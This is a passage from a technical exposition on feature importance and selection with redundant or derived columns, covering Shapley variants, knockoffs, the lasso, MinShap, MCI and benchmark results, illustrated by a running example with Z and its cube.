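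Rounding can arbitrarily break a tie between two redundant features. Suppose software computes C = Z³ from an exact Z and then stores both to one decimal place. Near Z = 2, C changes 12 times as fast as Z, so the stored C is the more precise record of Z. When Z is between −0.36 and 0.36, the stored C is always zero, so the stored Z is more precise. Each column then contains a little information that the other lacks, for reasons unrelated to the process that generates the outcome.

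### When different kinds of irrelevance coincide

Analysts often want to infer that a feature irrelevant in one sense is also irrelevant in another. Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which that inference is valid.

A feature is functionally irrelevant if a function's output never depends on it, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. For the function that generates the outcome, the two are equivalent if the other features never determine the feature's value, the function is smooth enough, and there is no noise. The last condition is stricter than necessary, since noise independent of all the features would not break the equivalence. The first is essential, because if the table contains both Z and C = Z³, each is conditionally irrelevant even though the function (Z + ∛C)/2 + W depends on both.

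A LOCO score of zero is also equivalent to conditional irrelevance if the models can represent the true relationship with and without the feature, and if the error measure depends on the whole predicted distribution. Squared error depends only on the predicted average, so it stays the same when we delete a feature that affects only how widely the outcome varies.

A model class that is too narrow can reverse the result of the asymmetry test. Suppose Y = Z³ + W + noise, and the proxy is Z³ plus an error with variance 1. The proxy adds no information about Y once Z is known, but a linear regression can't compute Z³ from Z. Deleting the proxy from the regression therefore raises the error by 5.14, while deleting Z raises it by only 0.08.

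A feature is causally irrelevant if intervening to change it leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. It is marginally irrelevant if it has no association with the outcome. The two are equivalent when an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, but only for the assigned feature. If an experimenter randomizes Z, C changes with it, so C will also be associated with the outcome even if C has no effect.

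### What can break a tie

The easiest evidence to get is a record of how the table was made, such as a script. If the record is correct and complete and contains the line C = Z³, then C was computed from Z, and an analyst can drop it to shorten the table. But the record shows only which column came first, and the outcome may depend on the other one. For example, a laboratory may measure a tumour's radius and compute its volume, even if the patient's prognosis depends on the volume.

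Researchers can tell whether the outcome Y depends on Z or C by running an experiment that changes one without the other. Suppose Z is the dose of a drug and C is a blood marker that normally equals Z³. A researcher could use a second treatment to set the marker at 8 in one group of patients and 0 in another. The average outcome would differ by 2 between the groups if Y = ∛C + W + noise, but would be the same in both if Y = Z + W + noise. With a noise variance of 1, about a dozen patients per group would usually be enough to tell. This test is valid only if the second treatment affects the outcome solely through the marker.

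An intervention that leaves the features correlated is much less informative. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues consider two correlated causes with effects β + δ and β − δ, where the researcher doesn't know which cause has the larger effect. Setting the first cause also moves the second, with a remaining correlation of r. The required number of trials is at least

(z_α + z_η)²σ² / (4δ²(1 − r)²),

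where σ² is the noise variance and the two z values depend on the acceptable error rates. With σ = 1, δ = 0.25 and conventional error rates, the minimum is about 25 trials at r = 0 and 2,500 at r = 0.9. If the second feature always follows the first exactly, no number of trials is enough. The problem arises only if the first feature affects the second. If their correlation comes from a common cause, setting the first leaves the second alone, so r is zero.

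Data from several environments, such as hospitals or years, can sometimes replace an experiment. If the same process generates the outcome in every environment, a regression on the true causes should give the same coefficients in each. Suppose Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z in one hospital and 0.6 in another. The slope of Y on Z is 1 in both hospitals, but the slope of Y on Q is 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second. An analyst can therefore reject Q. This is the idea behind invariant causal prediction.

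The method needs environments that change how the proxy relates to the true feature without changing how the true feature affects the outcome. If C equals Z³ in every hospital, both columns pass the test. Measurement error can also make the true feature fail the test. With an error variance of 0.5, the slope on the recorded Z is 0.67 in a hospital where Z has variance 1, and 0.89 in one where Z has variance 4.

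### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

An analyst who already knows the causal order of the features can use it to make Shapley values credit the source instead of splitting credit evenly. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. They drop the rule that features which always add the same amount get equal credit, but keep the other three Shapley properties. Their motivation is close to the running example. If one feature is known to cause and fully determine another, an analyst may want to give the first all the credit.

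*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps every order of the features but changes how hidden features are filled in. The value of a set S is the average prediction after setting the features in S to their known values. Setting Z to 2 makes C equal 8, but setting C to 8 leaves Z random. The next table gives each feature's credit in the row with Z = 2, C = 8 and W = 1.

| Model | Asymmetric | Causal |
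|---|---|---|
| Z + W | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| ∛C + W | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (Z + ∛C)/2 + W | 2, 0, 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 |

Asymmetric values always give Z all the credit for the shared signal. Causal values do so only when the model uses Z directly. If the model uses C, causal values split the credit between Z and C, because setting either feature changes the prediction.

In both papers, the causal order changes the explanation of real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Part of that credit may come from redundancy, since one of the later features has values such as "husband", which reveal a person's sex.

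Heskes and colleagues compared two days, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13 °C and a model predicted about 6,200 bicycle rentals. Interventional Shapley values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, asymmetric values attributed them mainly to season, and causal values gave credit to both temperature and season. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because it fits theories of how people assign causes, but say user studies still need to test this.

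Asymmetric values can also change when the user adds a causal arrow that represents no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. If the user declares that the first feature causes the second, even with a strength of zero, the asymmetric credits become 0 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second, while the causal credits stay at 1/4 each.

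The main objection to both methods is that the user must supply the ordering. The package *shapr* (2025) accepts a partial ordering, but for causal values the user must also say whether unordered features share a hidden cause. If a user declares that C causes Z, the asymmetric credits for the example row become 0 for Z and 2 for C, and nothing in the data contradicts this. The order is easy to look up when a script computed one column from another, but for two correlated measurements such as income and spending, it may be as uncertain as the question the analyst wanted to answer.

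Even a correct ordering of the features doesn't show which one the outcome depends on directly. If a drug works entirely by changing a blood marker that the dose fully determines, asymmetric Shapley values give the dose all the credit and the marker none.

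## Selecting features without keeping redundant copies

Feature selection keeps some columns of a table and deletes the rest. An importance score can rank Z and its copy C = Z³ equally, but a selector must keep both, one or neither, and the right choice depends on the aim. If the aim is a small table with no loss of accuracy, the selector should return a sufficient set, which predicts as well as all the columns together. In the running example, {Z, W} and {C, W} are both sufficient, and no smaller set is. Only {Z, W} is correct if the aim is to find the features that generate the outcome, but data alone cannot distinguish it from {C, W}.

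Zheng and Raskutti (2026, *MinShap*) start from the smallest sufficient set of features. Finding it could require searching all 2^p subsets of p features, so they instead use a rule that keeps a feature if it adds something beyond all the others combined. They note that the two definitions agree under standard uniqueness assumptions. The definitions disagree when there are exact copies, because the rule then keeps only W and loses half of the explainable variance.

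### Relevance minus redundancy

Peng, Long and Ding proposed a selector in 2005 that penalizes redundancy directly. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another:

1. Choose the feature with the highest mutual information with the outcome.
2. Give every remaining feature a score, which is its mutual information with the outcome minus its average mutual information with the features already chosen.
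3. Add the feature with the highest score, and repeat until the set has the required size.

Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1. Z, C and W then each have a relevance of 0.29 bits. If the selector picks Z first, W still scores 0.29 because it is independent of Z. C scores minus infinity because it is an exact copy of Z, and a continuous variable shares infinitely many bits with an exact copy. The selector therefore picks W second, which gives a sufficient set. A noisy proxy Q with a correlation of 0.9 has a relevance of 0.23 bits and a redundancy of 1.20, so it also scores lower than W.

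Whether Z or C enters the set depends on the software. Some programs estimate mutual information by sorting each column's values into bins. Ten equally wide bins between −3 and 3 spread Z out reasonably well, but ten between −27 and 27 put about 92% of C's values into two bins, so C looks less relevant than Z. If each bin holds the same number of rows instead, Z and C tie exactly.

The redundancy penalty doesn't depend on the outcome, so it also lowers the scores of features that are useful together. For example, two normally distributed features with a correlation of −0.9 might each explain 4% of the outcome's variance alone but 80% together. Once the selector has one of them, the other scores 0.03 for relevance minus 1.20 for redundancy, or −1.17, so the selector would choose a column of pure noise, which scores 0, over the second feature.

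The relevance term can also miss features that are informative only in combination. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each flip alone is independent of the outcome, so its relevance is zero, even though the two flips together determine the outcome.

### When the lasso finds the right columns

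The lasso selects features by setting the coefficients of the others to zero. If the outcome is a linear function of a few columns, the lasso can recover exactly those columns as the data grow, but only if the other columns satisfy the irrepresentable condition. For standardized columns, the check regresses each irrelevant column on the informative ones, multiplies each coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of that informative column's effect on the outcome, and adds the products. Each irrelevant column's sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

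For C the sum is 0.775, its correlation with Z, so the condition holds and the lasso keeps Z. For an identical second column of Z the sum is exactly 1 and the condition fails. It fails more clearly for a proxy that combines several informative features. Let

A = 0.6Z + 0.6W + 0.53U,

where U is independent standard normal noise. A correlates at only 0.6 with Z and with W, less than C does with Z, but its sum is 1.2. With unlimited data and a penalty of λ, the lasso uses only A when λ is between 0.7 and 1.2. Below 0.7 it uses all three columns, and A's coefficient is 0.71λ. So A stays in the model at every positive penalty below 1.2, although it adds nothing to Z and W. If the outcome were Z − W instead, the two coefficients would cancel and the lasso would ignore A.

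A filter that compares columns two at a time would not detect A. Common derived columns such as totals, averages and risk scores have this form.

### Knockoffs

The knockoff method pairs each feature with a synthetic counterpart and keeps the feature only if it is clearly more important than its counterpart. Model-X knockoffs, developed by Candès and colleagues, require no assumption about how the outcome depends on the features, but the analyst must know the features' joint distribution.

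1. For each feature Xⱼ, generate a knockoff X̃ⱼ without looking at the outcome. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit a model to the originals and knockoffs together. With the lasso, the statistic Mⱼ is the absolute coefficient of Xⱼ minus that of X̃ⱼ. Exchanging the two columns must reverse its sign.
3. Find the smallest positive threshold t at which (1 + number of features with M ≤ −t) / (number with M ≥ t) is at most q. Keep the features with M ≥ t.

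In this method, a feature is null if it adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. A null feature is as likely to score below its knockoff in importance as above it, so the number of features that score below their knockoffs can be used to estimate how many score above by chance. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected, at or below q. With q = 0.1 it must select at least ten features or none, so the running example would have to be part of a larger table.

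#### Why knockoffs cannot select a determined feature

If the other columns determine a feature, knockoffs have no power to select it, however strongly it predicts the outcome. The proof follows from the two exchange rules:

1. Let Xⱼ = h(X₋ⱼ) in every row, where X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features and h is any function.
2. Exchanging only Xⱼ with its knockoff must preserve the joint distribution, so (X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) has the same distribution as (Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ). The knockoff therefore also equals h(X₋ⱼ) in every row, which makes it identical to Xⱼ.
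3. Exchanging two identical columns changes nothing in the data, so Mⱼ stays the same. But the exchange must also turn Mⱼ into −Mⱼ. The only number equal to its own negative is zero.
4. The threshold is positive, so the procedure never selects a feature with Mⱼ = 0, as *Knockoffs with Side Information* (2020) also notes.

Z and C determine each other, so the procedure loses both, though it can still keep W. Neither more rows nor a better model in step 2 prevents this loss.

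Software can hide the problem by breaking the sign rule. If a column and its knockoff are identical, a lasso program that updates the original columns before the knockoffs would give the whole coefficient to the original. Mⱼ would then be positive for determined columns whether or not they are relevant, and the guarantee on false discoveries would no longer hold.

Candès and colleagues regard such cases as pathological. In their example, the third feature is the difference of the first two, the outcome depends on the sum of the first two, and all three features are null. They note that adding any amount of noise to the third feature makes the first two non-null again. That is true with unlimited data, but with limited data the original can still be hard to distinguish from its knockoff. For two normal columns with correlation ρ, if the knockoff construction treats both alike, each column's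 correlation with its own knockoff is at least 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.99. Exact relationships are also more common in tables full of computed columns than in genetics, where knockoffs had much of their early use.

#### Groups of copies

Dai and Barber's group knockoffs (2016) test groups of columns together. According to *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020), the exchange rule then has to hold only for entire groups. The knockoff of the pair (Z, Z³) can therefore be (Z̃, Z̃³), with a fresh Z̃. This differs from the original pair, so the test regains its power. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) recommends groups for the same reason in genome-wide studies, where neighbouring variants are often highly correlated.

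Selecting a group shows that at least one member carries information that features outside the group lack, but not which one. The groups also have to put proxies together with the features they stand in for. *Powerful Knockoffs* clusters features by correlation, which would separate Z from Z² because their correlation is zero. If the outcome depended on Z², both columns would then be null, and the procedure would have no basis for selecting either.

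### The generalized covariance measure

A simpler test of the same hypothesis, due to Shah and Peters (2020), needs two regressions per feature. The first predicts Xⱼ from the other features, and the second predicts the outcome from those same features. The generalized covariance measure (GCM) is the average product of the two prediction errors. If Xⱼ adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, this average is zero.

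With the noisy proxy Q in the table, the GCM for Z is the variance of Z given Q, which is 0.19. With C in the table, it is zero because C predicts Z perfectly. With real data, the errors from regressing Z on C would come only from imperfect fitting, so the test would measure how well the regression fit.

A feature can have a GCM of zero without being redundant. Suppose the outcome is Z² + W + noise and the table contains only Z and W. When Z and the outcome are each predicted from W, the error for Z is Z itself and the error for the outcome is Z² − 1 plus noise. The average product of these errors is zero. If the table contained Z² instead of Z, the GCM would be 2, so the test would detect the derived column even though it misses the true feature.

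### MinShap

The Shapley value averages what a feature adds over all the sets it could join. Zheng and Raskutti take the minimum instead. With v(S) again the variance that the features in S explain,

MinShap(j) = smallest value of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all sets S without j.

In their example, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise, with every variance equal to 1. Only X₃ affects the outcome directly.

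| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| MinShap | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap is designed to be zero exactly when conditional importance is zero. If a feature's conditional importance is zero, MinShap is zero too, because the set of all other features is one of the sets in the minimum. The converse needs the assumption, called null monotonicity, that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Then if MinShap is zero because the feature adds nothing to one set, the feature also adds nothing to the set of all other features, so its conditional importance is zero.

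This assumption fails when features interact or are measured with error. In the coin-flip example, neither flip explains any of the outcome alone, but either explains all of it once the other is included, so MinShap gives both zero. For measurement error, suppose the table contains Z + E and the error E, but not Z, where E has variance 1 and the outcome is Z plus noise. E alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but subtracting it from the other column recovers Z and raises the explained variance from 0.5 to 1. E therefore has a conditional importance of 0.5 but a MinShap of 0. Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from a faithful causal graph in which the outcome causes no feature. Their proof covers common effects of a feature and the outcome, but not common effects of two features, such as Z + E.

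In practice the algorithm draws K random orders, adds the features one at a time in each order, and records how much each addition lowers the error. At a 5% error rate, it keeps any feature whose smallest contribution exceeds about 2.45 standard errors. A variant called Max-p requires a significant contribution in every order.

If population MinShap and conditional importance are zero for the same features, the reason to prefer MinShap must be how well it can be estimated from data. Zheng and Raskutti simulated four outcomes with 20 features and 3,000 rows, 100 times each. MinShap and Max-p selected features more accurately than LOCO (refitting without a feature), GCM and the lasso. LOCO kept too many features and GCM too few. The overlap between the sets selected in two simulations (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.78–0.98 for MinShap and 0.67–0.74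 for LOCO. When Zheng and Raskutti repeated LOCO on many half-samples and kept only the features it selected in at least 80% of them, its overlap rose to 0.93–1.00 for three outcomes and fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for the fourth. This version of LOCO took much longer to run than MinShap.

These simulations provide little evidence about proxies because, in three of the four outcomes, the only specified correlations are between features that both affect the outcome. Some of those pairs enter as products, where correlation makes the features easier to select because each one also predicts the product on its own.

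Taking a minimum of noisy estimates also has a drawback, because the more orders the algorithm tries, the more likely one of them is to give a low value by chance. Zheng and Raskutti therefore also offer tests that require a contribution in only u of the K orders. Z contributes whenever it comes before C, which happens in half the orders, so with u below K/2 the tests would select both copies again.

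### Sufficient sets and true features

The next table shows what each method keeps in the running example with unlimited data and flexible regressions where the method allows them.

| Method | C = Z³ added | Q added, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance minus redundancy, two features | W and either Z or C | Z, W |
| Lasso, standardized columns | Z, W | Z, W |
| Knockoffs, GCM or MinShap | W | Z, W |
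| Any positive Shapley value | Z, C, W | Z, Q, W |

The lasso keeps whichever column has a linear relationship with the outcome, which is useful for prediction but doesn't identify the true column. It seems to succeed on both aims here, but an outcome generated as ∛C + W would produce exactly the same data, and the lasso would still keep Z even though C would then be the true signal.

A sufficient set can also omit a feature that enters the outcome's formula. In another example from Candès and colleagues, X₂ is 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the outcome's probability depends on X₁ + X₂. X₁ alone is sufficient because it determines X₂. They write that they "actually do not care about X₂". That is reasonable for prediction, but not for studying whether X₁ crossing zero has its own effect.

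An analyst who tests features separately can still get a sufficient set by deleting one feature at a time and retesting after each deletion. The clinic with two tests that always agree could likewise drop one, then check whether it still needs the other. The order of deletion determines whether Z or C remains.

### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues compared feature selectors and importance scores on ten simulated mechanisms. They generated seven datasets of each size (50, 500 and 5,000 rows), with both numerical and yes-or-no outcomes for every mechanism except the tenth, which has only numerical outcomes. Each dataset has 18 features, of which 12 are independent noise and six have the structure below.

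| Mechanism | The six structured features | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Linear | Independent | Their sum |
| 2. Squares | Independent | The sum of their squares |
| 3. Products | Independent | Products of three pairs |
| 4. Parity | Independent | Whether the signs in each pair agree |
| 5. Correlated proxies | Three signals, each with a noisy copy | The three signals |
| 6. Hidden causes | Noisy measurements of six hidden signals | The hidden signals |
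| 7. Chains | Two chains of three, each link adding noise | The last link of each chain |
| 8. Redundant pairs | Three signals, each with a near-copy | The average of each pair |
| 9. Squared proxies | Three signals, each with a noisy copy of its square | The squares of the signals |
| 10. Changing noise | Three features for the mean, three for the spread | Both |

For each method, they computed the share of total importance assigned to null features. They repeated this for several definitions of "null", such as adding no information, not lowering the error of a given kind of model, or having no causal effect. A method can therefore do well under one definition and badly under another on the same data.

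With correlated proxies (mechanism 5), correlation with the outcome gave the proxies high scores. The lasso gave them no credit and beat the methods based on prediction error under every definition of a null feature. This case favours the lasso because the outcome is linear and each proxy copies only one signal. Knockoffs also brought the proxies' scores close to zero, and separated them from the signals better as the number of rows grew. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero. Each true signal still adds a little beyond its proxy, but the sampling error was large enough that taking the minimum removed this contribution.

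With redundant pairs (mechanism 8), LOCO gave every structured feature so little importance that the noise columns had similar scores. The lasso kept one member of each pair, while knockoffs gave the near-copies some importance, though less than permutation importance and other scores based on how the prediction function uses its inputs did. The scoring is questionable here, because Raskutti and colleagues count the near-copy as adding no information and the original as adding some, although both contribute equally to the outcome. If the copy's error has variance δ², removing the copy raises prediction error by a multiple of δ², and removing the original raises it by the same multiple of δ²/(1 + δ²), which is slightly less. A selector that kept the copies and dropped the originals would therefore predict at least as well as one that did the reverse, yet it would score badly.

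For squared proxies (mechanism 9), the researchers deliberately restricted the methods based on prediction error to linear models. The lasso selected the noisy squares, which the paper describes in one place as null in terms of prediction error but lists as non-null in its table of definitions. The table is right, because a linear model needs the squares. Such a model can drop the original signals without increasing its error, since they have no linear relationship with the outcome. Permutation importance did well on this mechanism, but it had been given the true function, which uses the original signals. An analyst who had to fit a linear model would not have had that advantage.

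In the other mechanisms, most failures involved nonlinear outcomes. Correlation and the lasso missed the squares, products and parities, and GCM missed the squares. LOCO found the squares but not the products or parities, because its boosted trees failed to learn the interactions. MinShap gave zero to every feature for products and parities, as expected from the coin-flip example. It did better on the chains, where it correctly ignored the intermediate links, while SAGE, a Shapley value for prediction error, did worst of all the methods. The table in mechanism 6 contains only proxies, so no selector could have returned a true cause.

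None of the mechanisms contains exact copies, but real data caused a similar problem. Raskutti and colleagues also used 300 molecular features to distinguish two types of breast tumour in 461 samples. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest neighbour. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.77, so the features carried a signal, but MinShap gave all 300 a score of zero.

### A benchmark with products as decoys

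Neural networks for tabular data made feature selection an issue again, because irrelevant columns harm some of them more than they harm trees. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) took 12 real datasets and added columns until the additions made up 50% or 75% of the table. The added columns were random noise, original columns with noise added, or second-order features (products of randomly chosen original columns). Each selector had to return as many columns as the original table had. The researchers then trained a network on those columns and measured its accuracy.

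The selectors' rankings agreed most when the extra columns were random noise and least when they were products. Some disagreement is harmless, because two selectors can keep the same columns in a different order. But products also let selectors keep different sets of columns that carry the same information.

Cherepanova and colleagues proposed a selector of their own, Deep Lasso. During training it penalizes the network for being sensitive to its inputs:

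minimize α × loss + (1 − α) × Σⱼ ‖∂loss/∂Xⱼ‖.

For each column j, the last term takes the gradient of the loss with respect to that column in every row and combines these gradients into one length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Penalizing the sum of these lengths pushes some of them towards zero, as the lasso does with coefficients. After training, each column's length is its importance. For a linear model, applying the same penalty to the gradients of the model's output instead of the loss gives the ordinary lasso.

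This penalty favours the column that lets the network compute the outcome with the flattest function. If the outcome is ZW, the penalty measured on the model's output is 1 when the network uses the product column and 2 when it uses Z and W separately. If the outcome is Z + W, the penalty is lower for Z than for Z³, because recovering Z from Z³ requires a cube root, whose slope is infinite at zero. If the outcome is Z³ + W and the columns are standardized, the penalty is 3.9 with the cube and 5.2 with Z.

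The next table gives average ranks (lower is better) across the datasets when half the columns were extras. The first number is for a plain network and the second is for FT-Transformer, a transformer trained separately on each dataset.

| Selector | Noise | Corrupted columns | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.3, 3.7 | 2.6, 2.7 | 2.7, 2.4 |
| XGBoost importance | 2.3, 1.9 | 2.7, 2.4 | 3.8, 4.1 |
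| Attention | 3.8, 3.8 | 3.6, 3.4 | 3.5, 3.8 |
| One-column linear tests | 2.7, 2.8 | 7.3, 6.2 | 6.6, 6.3 |
| No selection | 8.1, 6.6 | 8.0, 6.1 | 4.5, 4.1 |

Deep Lasso ranked first among all the selectors for products, and attention, averaged over layers, heads and rows, ranked in the middle throughout. The bottom row, which shows results without selection, matters more for redundancy. Skipping selection was among the worst options when the extra features were noise, but average when they were products. On the House 16K dataset, every selector did worse than no selection in all three tests with products. Adding products sometimes improved accuracy. On the eye-movement data, the plain network was 63% accurate with products and no selection, but at most 59% accurate with noise columns, whichever selector was used.

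Selecting badly among redundant columns hurt accuracy much more than keeping them. When products made up 75% of the columns, selecting with one-column tests cut the plain network's accuracy on the Covertype data from 97% to 49%, and selecting by XGBoost importance cut it on the ALOI data from 95% to 46%. Both methods probably filled the available places with several versions of the same strong signal and left out weaker, independent signals.

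The benchmark measures only whether the selected set predicts well. Cherepanova and colleagues note that choosing a product of features over the features themselves may not be a bad thing. Deep Lasso's first place is therefore evidence that it finds sets sufficient for prediction with the networks of 2023, but not that it recovers the true features. Researchers have since turned to tabular foundation models and to whether these models need derived columns at all.

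### Does dropping derived columns cost accuracy?

Removing derived columns from a table loses no information if the original columns remain, but it can reduce accuracy because the model must then learn the formula itself. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how much this matters.

Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) found in *TabPrep* that derived columns still help considerably. Their program adds as many as 2,000 ratios, products, differences and sums, and several kinds of column computed from categories. It improved the average standing of a linear model, boosted trees, a neural network and the foundation model TabPFN-2.5 on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark. With the extra columns, TabPFN-2.5 overtook two newer foundation models that did not have them. The gains were especially large for the nonlinear models on datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 rows.

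In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 13 of the smaller TabArena datasets. They tried up to 26 ways of changing the columns and recorded the best one for each dataset. The median best gain in classification fell from 1.21 points of F1 score for the first TabPFN to 0.25 for the third. In regression, the reduction in error fell from 2.06% for the second version to 0.19% for the third. The typical change brought no gain for any version, and even the best-case figures overstate the gains because the researchers picked the best change by its test results.

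Much of the conflict comes from the studies' use of different models. Wu and colleagues also ran TabPrep, and on a dataset of aircraft-wing noise it lowered TabPFN-2.5's error from 1.134 to 1.030 but raised TabPFN-3's from 1.008 to 1.022. The newer model was more accurate without derived columns than the older one was with them. Wu and colleagues also used datasets of at most 1,538 rows and applied each change to the default model. Tschalzev and colleagues tuned 200 configurations and used TabPrep in only a quarter of them, so tuning could drop the new columns where they didn't help. It is still unclear whether the newest models gain from derived columns on large tables.

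Automatic selection did no better than automatic construction. Wu and colleagues tried four selection methods with the newest versions of TabPFN and TabICL, and none of the 20 combinations of method and dataset improved a regression result. On the wing-noise data, choosing columns by their relation to the outcome nearly doubled TabPFN-3's error, to 1.986. That dataset has only five columns, and the selector evidently removed information that the remaining columns could not replace.

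With a recent foundation model and a small table, an analyst can probably drop the derived column Z³ with little loss in performance, as long as Z stays. A linear model, however, may depend entirely on Z³. Many industrial tables also no longer contain the original data. If a table records a customer's average spending over the last month but not the individual purchases, the average is the only record of that signal, and no model can rebuild it once it is dropped.

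## Scores that credit shared information

An analyst who must keep every column can still change how a score credits the signal several columns share. Most methods for doing this divide credit more consistently than Shapley values do, but they do not identify the informative feature.

### Scoring groups of features

The simplest approach is to score related columns together. If Z and C = Z³ form one group and W forms another, then marginal, conditional and Shapley importance are all 1 for each group. Adding copies of Z to the first group doesn't change these scores.

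Grouping also avoids impossible rows when explaining a single prediction. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compares a refused loan applicant with an accepted one. It switches the features one at a time from the accepted applicant's values to the refused applicant's, and averages each feature's effect on the model's output over all orders. For example, suppose the model is Z + W + (C − Z³), the accepted applicant has zeros everywhere, and the refused one has Z = 2, C = 8 and W = 1. Switching every feature separately gives −6 for Z, 8 for C and 1 for W, the same as the interventional Shapley values. Switching Z and C together gives 2 for the pair and 1 for W.

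Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divide a group's credit among its members. Like Shapley values, they average what a feature adds over different orders, but only over orders that keep each group's members together. Four of the six orders of Z, C and W keep Z and C together. Averaging over those four gives 0.5 for Z, 0.5 for C and 1 for W, the same as the Shapley values.

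Shapley and Owen values differ when features interact. For the outcome ZW + noise, adding copies of Z raises the Shapley value of W, but W's Owen value stays at 1/2, and each of the m versions of Z gets an Owen value of 1/(2m). With the noisy proxy Q at ρ = 0.9 instead of exact copies, the Owen values of Z, W and Q are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, while the Shapley values are 0.23, 0.635 and 0.135. Grouping therefore keeps redundancy in Z from changing W's score, but it gives the proxy more credit than the Shapley value does.

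Owen values also bring back the impossible rows in the loan example. The pair still gets 2 in total, but dividing that total between Z and C requires switching them separately, which again gives −6 and 8.

#### How the clustering affects the result

The analyst first has to find the groups. A common method is to measure the dependence between every pair of columns, link the pairs above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a group. The scikit-learn example on breast cancer data uses hierarchical clustering with rank correlation, which would group Z with Z³ but leave out Z². Distance correlation or mutual information would include Z².

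With linear correlation, the grouping can depend on small changes in the threshold. Suppose the table contains Z, Z³, Z⁵ and W. The correlation is 0.77 between Z and Z³, 0.88 between Z³ and Z⁵, and 0.49 between Z and Z⁵. W always forms its own group and gets 1, but the Owen values of the other columns vary:

| Threshold | Groups apart from {W} | Owen values of Z, Z³, Z⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | {Z}, {Z³}, {Z⁵} | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
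| 0.85 | {Z}, {Z³, Z⁵} | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.75 | {Z, Z³, Z⁵} | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.85, Z gets twice as much credit as each of its copies only because the clustering put it in a group by itself. Z⁵ would have had the same advantage if it had been grouped alone instead.

A low correlation threshold can group separate signals. Column A from the lasso example has a correlation of 0.6 with both Z and W, so a threshold of 0.5 groups all three columns, even though Z and W are independent. The group's score of 2 is correct but no longer distinguishes the two signals.

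Even a measure that detects every kind of dependence between two columns can miss redundancy among three. Let columns Z and W be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a third column be their product. Any two of these columns are independent, so no pairwise measure links them, but any two determine the third. Grouping columns by a pairwise measure would therefore put each in its own group, and each would have a conditional importance of zero because the other two determine it.

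### Scores that ignore added copies

Catav and colleagues proposed marginal contribution feature importance (MCI) in 2021 as a score that does not fall when the table gains a copy. With v(S) again the variance that the features in S explain,

MCI(j) = largest value of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all sets S without j.

MinShap takes the smallest of the same differences. In the running example, Z, C and W all have an MCI of 1. Adding C cannot change the score of Z or W, because any set that contains C has the same value as one that contains Z instead. However, MCI scores no longer add up to the explainable variance. With ten versions of Z in the table, they total 11, although the features together explain only 2.

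MCI does not separate a signal from its proxy. At ρ = 0.9, the scores for Z, Q and W are 1, 0.81 and 1. Q ranks below Z because it is a weaker predictor, not because it is a proxy. If W's coefficient in the outcome were 0.5, W would score 0.25, far below Q's 0.81.

The guarantee also does not cover every redundant column. Suppose the added column is ZW. On its own it explains none of Y = Z + W + noise, but once it is known, adding Z also determines W, so Z adds the full 2. The scores for Z, ZW and W are therefore 2, 1 and 2. Adding ZW doubles the scores of both true features, even though it contains no information beyond Z and W.

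#### Removing the dependence first

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, propose a score (UMFI) that should not change when the table gains any column computed from the existing ones. They state this as an axiom, which also requires an exact copy to get the same score as the original. The method has three steps:

1. Transform the other features into a set S that is independent of feature j, but that together with j still contains all the information about the outcome.
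2. Measure how well S predicts the outcome.
3. Add feature j and measure again. The score is the improvement.

In the running example, step 1 of scoring Z removes C entirely, because Z determines it, and leaves W. Adding Z then raises the explained variance from 1 to 2, so Z scores 1. C and W also score 1. With the noisy proxy, Z, C and W score 1, 0.81 and 1, the same as their marginal importance. The explained-variance score always equals marginal importance if all variables are jointly normal and linear regression removes the dependence. UMFI differs from marginal importance when features interact. For the outcome ZW + noise, Z has a marginal importance of 0 but an ultra-marginal importance of 1.

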